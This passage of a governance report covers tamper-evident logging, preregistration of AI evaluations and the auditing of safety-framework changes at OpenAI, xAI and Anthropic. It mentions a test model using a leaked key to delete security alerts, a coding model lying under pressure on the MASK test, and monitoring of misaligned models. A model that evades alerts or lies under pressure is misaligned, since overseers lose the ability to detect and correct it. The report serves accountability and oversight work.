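A later case shows that public logs need someone to check them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. The certificates were in public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service, but it didn't learn of them until September 2025. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, its filters couldn't handle the volume, and it hadn't turned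 on alerts for all its domains. Staff also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. It called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that connects to the service doesn't require certificates to be logged.

An AI developer could easily copy the technology, but it would lack two of the conditions Certificate Transparency depends on. First, customers' software doesn't reject a model whose release decision is missing from a log. A government or a large cloud provider could create a similar incentive by refusing to run a model until the developer supplied an inclusion proof for its release decision. Second, the log needs readers who know what an entry should contain, as Google knew which certificates it had requested. At Aldmoor, M. Dudek knows what objection the record should include. The company could give every objector and tester a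 signed receipt for their own entry, and they could check the receipt against later roots.

### Choosing where to anchor

A timestamp service will stamp any hash a customer sends. On March 9, Aldmoor could get genuine stamps for two versions of a file, one showing a score of 54% and the other 49%, then show a court whichever it preferred. An anchor should therefore prove the date and also make it difficult to register two versions.

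| Outside party | What must a checker rely on? | Could Aldmoor register two versions unnoticed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp service | The service's honesty and the security of its signing key | Yes | The service may close |
| Public log | Enough honest witnesses | Not if it must use a single named log | Somebody has to run the log and watch it |
| Newspaper | Surviving copies in libraries | Unlikely, if the notice always appears in the same place | Slow, and gives only the day |
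| Blockchain | A network that keeps running and doesn't rewrite its history | Yes, unless it names its account in advance | Fees, and nobody can remove an entry |
| Regulator | Officials who keep the hashes safely | Not if they accept only one numbered series | Officials may have no system for accepting hashes |

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is the only kind of anchor that doesn't require the parties to a dispute to agree in advance on whom to trust. They compare it with timestamp services and public logs, but not with newspapers or regulators. They acknowledge that a checker still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, that the blockchain won't help if the company loses the record itself, and that a public log or timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed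 on an auditor.

AI developers usually know who will examine them, so a blockchain adds little. They would do better to have a timestamp service stamp each entry within minutes and to send a single numbered series of roots to an auditor or regulator. Large developers in California could include the latest root in the risk summaries they already send to the state, with almost no extra work.

Hash functions can weaken with age, which matters for records that a company has to keep for ten years. If cryptographers begin to doubt SHA-256, the company should hash the full record again with a newer function and anchor the result before anyone can forge the old hashes.

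### Committing to a secret record

A company may want to seal its decision now and disclose it later. Publishing SHA-256("approved") wouldn't keep the decision secret, because a competitor could hash "approved" and "rejected" and see which one matched. Abak warns that anyone can test guesses against the hash of predictable content. Someone who knew the wording of Aldmoor's test result but not how many of the 200 tasks the model completed could try all 201 possibilities almost instantly on a laptop.

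The remedy is to add a random value. Aldmoor generates 32 random bytes, r, and publishes:

- Commitment = SHA-256(r ‖ "approved")

Aldmoor keeps r secret until it reveals the decision. An outsider trying to work out the decision from the hash would also have to guess r, which has 2^256 possible values. To reveal the decision, Aldmoor publishes r and the word "approved", and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. Aldmoor can't change its answer to "rejected", because it would need to find another value of r that gave the same hash with that word.

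Every entry in a Merkle tree needs its own random value, including entries the company never plans to reveal. The inclusion proof for Aldmoor's test result contains L1, the hash of the test plan. If the test plan had no random value, the person who received the proof could guess what the plan said and check each guess against L1.

A company that regrets its decision might claim to have lost r, so it should deposit a copy of r with a trustee in advance and agree on a disclosure date. It might also commit to both "approved" and "rejected" on the same day and later open only the convenient one. To prevent this, it should put all its commitments in one numbered log that witnesses watch, and promise to open every one.

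Companies can also encrypt entries and disclose them selectively. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each entry has its own key, so a company can give an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand only the keys to those three. The software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

### Deleting personal data

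Aldmoor's entries name people, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. The right has exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep the data. But if Aldmoor had to remove M. Dudek's name from the release decision, the edit would break the chain just as a fraudulent edit would.

Aldmoor can solve this by planning for deletion before it seals the entry. It can keep the name and a random value in an ordinary database, and put only the commitment to them in the sealed entry. To delete the name, it erases both from the database and any backups. The chain remains valid, and the remaining commitment can't be matched to a name. If the entry held a plain hash of the name instead, anyone with a staff list could hash each name and find the right one. For the same reason, a company should never put names or plain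 hashes of names on a blockchain.

Another method is to encrypt the personal data and destroy the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the key to a single entry isn't enough in their system, because the software can derive it again from the batch key. The company also has to destroy or replace the batch key and make sure that nobody can recreate the old one from the master secret used to generate batch keys. Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps data and whether the remaining information can still be linked to a person.

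For routine deletion, Crosby and Wallach designed a tree in which each entry carries attributes, such as an expiry date. The keeper can then delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those an agreed rule allowed.

A company could also misuse privacy law to delete an inconvenient objection. Aldmoor should seal the objector's name separately from the objection, so that it can erase "M. Dudek" and keep "Two days is too short". A new entry should record the deletion, its legal basis and who authorised it.

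### What the 2026 proposals built and measured

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to AI records. Their cryptography is mostly standard, and none of the four discussed here reports a trial inside a company that develops frontier models.

Ojewale and colleagues come closest to covering a full decision record. Their open-source Python library logs training runs and evaluations automatically, while staff type in approvals and waivers. A function recomputes the hash chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The library doesn't anchor hashes outside the company, so a company using it unmodified could still rewrite the whole chain. They suggest outside anchoring as an option. They also describe the extra computing overhead as modest but report no measurements of it.

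*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures speed. Its prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, handled about 27,000 requests per second when it didn't wait for the disk to confirm each entry. When it did wait, so that a crash couldn't erase a confirmed entry, it handled about 242 per second, and the median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. This slowdown matters for a log of everything an AI agent does, but a company that approves a few releases a month should always wait for the disk. Sealing 100,000 records in a Merkle tree took 97 milliseconds. The paper also discloses that the software released with the earlier paper it builds on did not reproduce that paper's performance claims, which is a good reason to ask for measurements.

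Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether their system could detect tampering by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten, missing only those at the final entry, because no later hash depends on it. With a Merkle tree, the system caught all ten. Neither version detected a complete alternative history, with every hash recomputed, until the researchers added an outside anchor. The plain chain's 90% detection rate therefore applies only when a tamperer leaves the other hashes unchanged.

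The anchoring itself is cheap. The researchers measured on a test network how much computation it needs, then projected that a thousand anchors, enough for 100,000 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those rates, anchoring Aldmoor's four entries separately would cost about one cent or about $28.

Abak mainly defines what each record can prove. AIREP has separate records for a decision, the instruction that followed, the action taken and the effect observed. Aldmoor's release decision lists a filter that covers every customer from launch, but a signed decision doesn't show that anyone switched the filter on. Under Abak's scheme, the system that runs the filter would have to produce a separate record to show that.

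An outside developer wrote a program to check AIREP records, and its results matched the expected answers in 17 of 18 cases. The project attributes the one mismatch to a mistake in its own expected answers, which the developer had received in advance. Outsiders have built one program that produces AIREP records and another that checks them, but for different versions of the format, so nobody has yet shown that two independent programs can exchange these records. Abak reports no speed measurements.

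## Fixing tests and thresholds before the results are known

A hash that Aldmoor gave its auditor on March 9 would show what the test result was that day, but the auditor would also need an earlier hash of the test plan to confirm that Aldmoor chose the 50% threshold and the scoring rule before anyone saw the score. Recording a test plan and its success criteria before the results are known is called preregistration. Medical researchers have preregistered trials for more than two decades, and others have checked how closely the trials follow their plans.

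Preregistration matters in medicine because a trial measures many things. Suppose a heart drug does nothing, and researchers compare patients on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck. The chance that at least one shows a difference is 40%. If the researchers can choose the outcome afterwards, they could present that one as the purpose of the trial, and nobody reading the paper could tell.

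### How a registered trial works

Researchers running a clinical trial enter it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. They name the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment, and state how and when they will measure it. In a trial of an epilepsy drug, "seizure rate" alone would be too vague, because doctors and relatives may count different numbers of seizures.

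If the plan changes, the researchers update the entry, and the registry dates the new version and keeps the old one. Once they have collected and checked the data, they lock the dataset so that nobody can add to it, then analyse it and report every outcome in the plan. CONSORT, a reporting guideline that hundreds of medical journals endorse, allows researchers to change outcomes after the trial begins if they describe each change and give the reason.

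US law and medical journals set different deadlines for registering clinical trials. Federal regulations (42 CFR Part 11, not the FDA's Part 11 on electronic records) give the sponsors of many drug and device trials until 21 days after the first patient enrols. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires registration by the time the first patient enrols, as a condition of publication. The extra three weeks rarely matter in a three-year trial, but an AI developer can finish some evaluations in an afternoon, so a 21-day allowance would let it write the plan after seeing every result.

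The registry holds only a summary of the trial. The sponsor and the doctors who run the trial keep the full file, under a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together medicines regulators and drug companies. Under the 2025 revision, ICH E6(R3), they should keep the "essential records" an inspector needs to judge how they ran the trial and whether the results are reliable. These include the full trial plan, called the protocol, and its amendments. The records should have version numbers where appropriate and, where necessary, show who wrote, reviewed and approved them, with dates and signatures. An AI developer could likewise publish a short entry for each evaluation and privately keep enough detail for an auditor to repeat the evaluation.

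ClinicalTrials.gov, the trial registry that Congress provided for in 1997, keeps old versions of its entries public. Carlisle (2022), in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories*, warns that people often treat an entry as permanent, although whoever is responsible for the trial can edit the entry at any time. Each edit creates a new numbered version with its submission date, so a reader can compare the primary outcome in version 1 with the one listed when the trial ended.

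Doing this for hundreds of trials used to be very slow, because the registry's API provided only the latest version of each entry. Carlisle wrote a free program, cthist, that downloads every version of an entry from ClinicalTrials.gov or the German registry and puts them in a table.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

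Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers could have presented that measure as the trial's goal, about half of the later trials might have reported success, close to the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations, including whether newer trials more often compared treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, which would make a benefit harder to show. Placebo use was similar in both periods, at 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. Large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

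The study can't establish that registration caused the drop, as its authors acknowledge, because every later trial registered and no earlier one did. Other things also changed around 2000, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of registration. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became more directly involved in running trials. The study also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before its results were published. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many probably registered after they had begun.

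### Changes that only the history shows

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) used cthist to study the registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 23% of them, the trial's researchers changed the registered primary outcome after the trial began, and in 8% they changed it after publishing the results.

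The team also compared the registry with the published paper for a random sample of 292 trials. Counting both kinds of change, a primary outcome changed in 55% of the trials. In 23% the change was major, meaning that the researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. Researchers disclosed the change in the paper for only two of the 161 trials that had one.

In 41 of the 292 trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper, so a reviewer could have found the change only by checking older versions of the entry.

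These figures don't show how many researchers were hiding bad results. Minor changes, such as adding detail about a measurement, were more common than major ones, and the reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a paper matched its registry entry. Companies changed their entries more often than other sponsors, but Holst and colleagues suggest this could reflect better reporting. Disclosure may also be better in other groups of trials. In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, researchers had justified the switch in 16 of 104 trials, and in *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, they had justified eight of 19 changes.

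Even when someone finds an undisclosed change, a correction may not follow. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The team compared each paper with the plan in force before the trial began, accepted any change that the paper disclosed, and still found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these weren't in the plan.

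The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average of 150 days.

Editors at *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. Doing so took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a problem for the people who oversee the registries. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that prespecification should not be treated as beyond question, because early entries are often vague or outdated and a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice.

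The *Annals* editors were right that registry entries can be unreliable. Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, in two registries and a protocol. But researchers with a flawed plan should change it openly, which CONSORT allows. The COMPare team did this when it added two outcomes to its own study and disclosed them.

The registries had preserved the evidence, but the journals often failed to act on it. They could have refused a paper until its authors explained the changes. Holst and colleagues recommend that journals assign trained staff to read the histories and that registries mark trials with major changes. Software could also send alerts, as *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers* proposes. An AI developer that sets up a public register of test plans should therefore name someone to compare each plan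 with the system card before the release.

### What a test plan for an AI model should fix

Aldmoor's test plan already specifies the model, policy version, threshold, task set, number of attempts and scoring rule. Several other choices can affect whether a model crosses a threshold, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) illustrates.

One rule to fix before testing is how many successes, out of how many attempts, count as a pass. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, a model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if it succeeds once. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 81% of the time, but only 10% of the time if staff allowed a single attempt.

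How a developer counts refusals also affects the score. On one biology test, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts these responses as successes so that a cautious model doesn't appear less capable than it is. A developer that counted them as failures could get a much lower score from the same answers.

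The plan should also include a rule for tasks that staff can't run. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on those 34. Its score on all 40 could have been from about 77%, if it had failed the other six, to about 92%, if it had passed them. A plan could require staff to report this range, and to treat the model as over the threshold if the top of the range is.

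If a developer uses several tests, it has to decide in advance how to combine them. OpenAI treats strong results on all three of its cyber tests as necessary, but not sufficient, for a finding of High capability. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90% chance of a strong result on each test, and the results are independent. It would get strong results on all three 73% of the time. If the developer added two more such tests, it would get strong results on all five only 59% of the time. Under this rule, adding a test after seeing the first results can only make it easier for the model to stay below the threshold.

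Staff can use older models to build the tasks and fix faults in them, then freeze the task set and register the plan before the first scored run on the new model. But AI developers often test a model repeatedly during training, so when Aldmoor's staff write the plan for the final version, they may already know that last week's version scored 47%. The plan should list these earlier scores so readers can see what staff knew when they chose the threshold.

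The test tasks may have to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker or let developers train models to pass. The developer can still publish the threshold and scoring rules, and deposit a sealed copy of the tasks with an auditor. It should also put all its plans in one numbered list, as with sealed decisions.

### Changing a test after seeing the results

GPT-5.3-Codex exposed two faults in OpenAI's tests. In one scenario, the model had to break into a network without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log that the testers had left accessible by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI closed the gap and repeated the test, and the model failed. In a second scenario, the model took a password from the same logging service, but after the fix it found the route that OpenAI had intended.

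The first fix turned a success into a failure, which a developer eager to release a model would prefer. OpenAI had a good reason, because the accessible log was a fault in the test. But a real attacker would also exploit a careless mistake, and OpenAI described the model's behaviour as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The model's official score was 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%. Counting the earlier success would make it 13, or 87%. OpenAI described both runs, so readers can judge for themselves.

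A change to the plan is easier to defend if staff would have made it whatever the score, for example because a server failed or answers had leaked into the training data. The amendment should state whether the person who proposed it had seen any results. If staff can still run the original test, they should report the scores from both versions.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards covered only models that can also carry out long tasks on their own, an ability OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card, dated February 5, 2026, that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous.

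Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

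Another passage in the framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. In the long-range autonomy row of a table of capabilities it was still studying, OpenAI said it would require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model had High capability in any of the main categories. Because that row is about autonomy, OpenAI could argue that only autonomous models need the report. Its critics could answer that the sentence's only condition is High capability. The separate requirement in the cybersecurity row remains under either reading.

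Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It had no robust tests or thresholds for this, so it relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The experts concluded that the model did not have this capability.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. But OpenAI wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

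If OpenAI had registered a plan in January that named the substitute tests and the scores that would count as long-range autonomy, readers could have checked its conclusion. Staff would also have had to write down what a High cyber result required, and might have noticed the ambiguity before the release.

OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards because it couldn't stop harm as it happened. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the framework's wording in a future version, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it was still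 preparing a new version in August.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI came closer to preregistration, because it published its 50% limit on dishonesty before it reported Grok Code Fast 1's rate of 71.9%. The framework in which xAI (2025) set the limit is dated August 20, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 26. The limit applies to the MASK test, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie.

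In the card, xAI defended the result by saying that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent. It also judged the overall risk low, partly because the model had less knowledge than Grok 4 of subjects such as biological weapons. The card does not mention the 50% limit.

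The limit had no stated exception for coding models. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said it ran most of the tests it had used on Grok 4 for this reason. In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, said xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The limit itself is worded as a condition for deployment, so xAI would have a weak defence if it pointed to the framework's introduction, which describes its thresholds as ones xAI "may utilize". SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

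Outsiders could detect the conflict by comparing two public documents. They couldn't do the same with OpenAI's finding on autonomy, because OpenAI had not set a threshold. But xAI's limit still left important choices open, such as whether the model should reason before answering. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a later model had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned first and 63% when it didn't, so it could meet the limit or exceed it depending on that setting.

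Gallagher reports that another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Two results just below the limit could be a coincidence. xAI could also have trained its models to meet the limit, which might have made them more honest or only better at the test. Or it could have chosen the settings after seeing the scores, which a registered plan would have exposed.

The test can also change. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". Before comparing its results with the 2025 limit, a reader would need to know how the two tests differ and whether the limit still applied. xAI published new frameworks in December 2025 and June 2026, so checking the limit would mean finding the version in force when Grok 4.5 was released.

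Preregistration can't make a poor test useful. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, a model could meet the limit on MASK under a perfect preregistration plan and still be dangerous.

### Tests that go out of date

Developers could object that AI tests change too fast for anyone to fix them in advance. OpenAI revised its cyber tests in several releases between April 2025 and February 2026. As models improved, it stopped reporting results on high-school and college-level hacking puzzles. Four of the 15 network scenarios in the GPT-5.3-Codex card were new.

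Adding scenarios to a test can greatly change a model's score. In the card, the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight of the 11 older scenarios, or 73%, but none of the four new ones, which lowered its score to 53%. If the threshold had been 60%, it would have been above the threshold on the old set and below it on the expanded set. OpenAI made comparison possible by reporting how two earlier Codex models did on the new scenarios. A developer that updates a test should also report earlier models' results on the new version, then reconsider the threshold before testing the next model.

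Planned tests can also miss a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, created new tests from the behavior it had observed, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access.

These are good reasons not to fix a test for years, but a plan only has to stay fixed until staff have the result, which took a week at Aldmoor. A developer can write a new plan with new tasks for every release. If staff notice something unexpected during testing, they can investigate it, record the work as unplanned, and add a test for it to the next plan.

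A developer can keep this flexibility without letting staff explain away a bad result. It can accept any evidence, planned or not, as a reason for more caution, but classify a model as below the threshold only on the basis of the planned test. Under this rule, OpenAI could still pause access to a model because of behaviour nobody had predicted, but xAI could not have exempted coding models after seeing a score of 71.9%. A faulty test would sometimes delay a safe model until staff had corrected the test, registered a new plan and run the test again.

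## Publishing a change to a safety policy

A safety framework has to last much longer than a registered test plan, which staff need only until they have the result. Its developer will sometimes have good reasons to change the framework. A test may become too easy, or a rule may turn out to be ambiguous. Outsiders can judge such a change fairly only if they can find every difference between the versions and work out when each version applied.

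### What to publish with an edit

In June, Aldmoor's board raised the threshold on the network-attack test from 50% to 60%. The entry for that decision is in the company's internal log, which the public can't read, so Aldmoor also needs a public notice:

- Document: Aldmoor Safety Framework, version 2.2, replacing version 2.1.
- Dates: Approved June 15, 2026. Published June 16. Effective July 1.
- Change: In section 3, "50% or more" becomes "60% or more".
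- Effect: Less strict. A model that scores at least 50% but less than 60% will no longer need added safeguards. Aldmoor 4, which scored 54%, keeps the ones it has.
- Reason: Outside experts found the simulated networks easier to attack than real ones. Report attached.
- Evidence against: The experts examined only 30 of the 200 networks.
- Other changes: Two spelling corrections.
- Files: Version 2.1, version 2.2 and a redline, each at a permanent address, with their hashes.

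A system card can cite a safety policy's version number to identify the rules that applied to a release. Even a spelling correction needs a new number, because otherwise two different texts would have the same one. Sequential numbering also helps readers notice a missing version, such as 2.2 when they can find only 2.1 and 2.3.

A reader learns something different from each of the three dates. A model released on June 20 still has to meet the 50% threshold, but whoever approved that release already knew the threshold was about to rise. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has only a "last updated" date, so a reader can't tell when the company's leaders approved it.

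A redline shows even the edits that the developer thought too small to mention. Readers can check it by running the two versions through comparison software. They can then look for each marked passage in the changelog, and any substantive change without an entry is an omission. After a complete rewrite, nearly every line is marked and the redline is almost useless, so the developer should list every commitment in the old version and either give its new location or say that it was removed.

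A good reason for a policy change contains a claim that somebody could dispute, unlike "we have streamlined this section". For example, when Anthropic loosened its footnote on insider threats in May 2025, it argued that a dangerous model was more likely to reach large numbers of people through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft.

Old versions need their own addresses because other documents link to them. If Aldmoor used a single address for whichever version of its framework was current, the link in the March system card would lead to the version with the 60% threshold from July. Aldmoor could still replace the old file on its own server, so the notice includes hashes.

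### OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite

Fine-tuning is extra training that specialises a model for a task, and an attacker could use it to make a model more dangerous. OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would measure the worst case it knew of by testing versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) makes a much narrower promise. It says that testing should match the access OpenAI expects people to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI no longer promises to test fine-tuned versions of models that it keeps on its own servers.

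OpenAI attached a list of 12 changes to the new framework, and none of them mentions this change. In the closest entry, OpenAI promises more detail on how it draws out a model's capabilities and refers to "a range of techniques", which might lead a reader to expect more testing. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't mention fine-tuned models either. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it didn't claim the list was complete.

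Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). He also said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated, and that the update was probably a lot of work and not strictly required.

The narrower rule is easier to defend than the way OpenAI introduced it. Most people who use a model through OpenAI's service can't retrain it freely, and the company still aims to test versions that almost never refuse a request. But someone who stole the weights could give the model extra training in, say, virology, which a version that only stops refusing would lack.

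OpenAI did run such tests when its new rule called for them, checking whether malicious fine-tuning could bring its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b up to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR reviewed the methods and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations (METR, 2025).

Comparing the two frameworks turns up other changes that OpenAI didn't list. The table also includes two that it did.

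| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning as an example of what to do before releasing weights | No |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubles | No fixed multiple | No |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside evaluators, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing and they are available | No |
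| Board of directors | Receives documentation without having to ask | Can require reports | No |
| Critical cyber threshold, first route | Model can develop exploits "across all software projects" | Model can develop them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |
| Persuasion | One of four categories of risk that OpenAI tracks | Handled outside the framework | Yes |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Lower priority | Yes |

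The change to the cyber threshold made the policy stricter, because a model can now reach Critical without being able to attack all software. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and described it as able to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Astra might not have qualified on that basis under the 2023 wording. OpenAI left out at least one change that made it look more careful, which suggests the list was incomplete partly through carelessness or a wish to be brief.

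Readers could at least argue about the changes that OpenAI did list. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its threshold for severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

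The rewrite also improved some things. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked. A single verdict on the whole document, such as "stronger" or "weaker", wouldn't show which parts improved and which didn't.

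OpenAI may already have a fuller explanation. The 2023 framework required a team that wanted to change the policy to write a case for the change, with the evidence for and against it. The 2025 version has no such requirement, but if staff followed the 2023 rule when making the 2025 changes, an internal document should explain why OpenAI removed the fine-tuning tests. An auditor could ask for that document.

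### New rules outside the framework

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and intended to involve outside organisations. Two weeks later, it rated Astra as Critical and still linked to the April 2025 version. It published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, but version 2 appears to have still been the current framework in early December.

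In the meantime, OpenAI had put new rules in the August blog post, including rules for the monitoring it introduced after the Hugging Face attack. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. None of this is in version 2, so someone who read only the framework would have an outdated understanding of OpenAI's rules.

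The gap also makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its framework. Version 2 requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In mid-August, OpenAI had paused a significant number of Astra workloads, but some training and evaluations continued under new security requirements. At that point it had said only that Astra might be Critical, so the rule may not yet have applied. If it did, it is unclear whether requirements in a blog post count as the missing standard. OpenAI could have settled that question by publishing the requirements as version 2.1.

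Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* and The Next Web added to the confusion by describing the framework as mostly dating from 2023. The basic idea of the thresholds does date from then, but the 2023 text also included promises about fine-tuned models and audits that OpenAI had since dropped.

### Anthropic's versions and redlines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. This is stricter than California's rule, which allows 30 days after a material change. Anthropic promises to keep the current version online but makes no such promise for earlier ones, although its policy page listed all of them when the company updated it in May 2026.

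That page had redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed so much that a redline would have been hard to read. The lack of a redline for version 2.1, from March 2025, is harder to excuse. Anthropic's web page describes that version as "minor updates" and lists three. The changelog inside the policy also records that Anthropic had dropped a commitment about its AI Safety Levels, the numbered sets of safeguards it used at the time. Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

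Anthropic disclosed the change in a changelog at the end of the policy and explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups that match the levels. Someone who relied on the web page would have missed the change. A redline would have made it much easier to find.

The changelog for version 2.0 gives more detail about what changed. Anthropic says it removed a commitment to protect models at the second safeguard level from distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It also says it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. It explains that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A supporter of preregistration would object that staff can now choose the tests later, but could easily find the change in the changelog.

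### One threshold, three wordings

In version 3.0 of its safety policy, from February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told the company that this was ambiguous. It could mean that AI progress as a whole had doubled, or only that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1, five weeks later.

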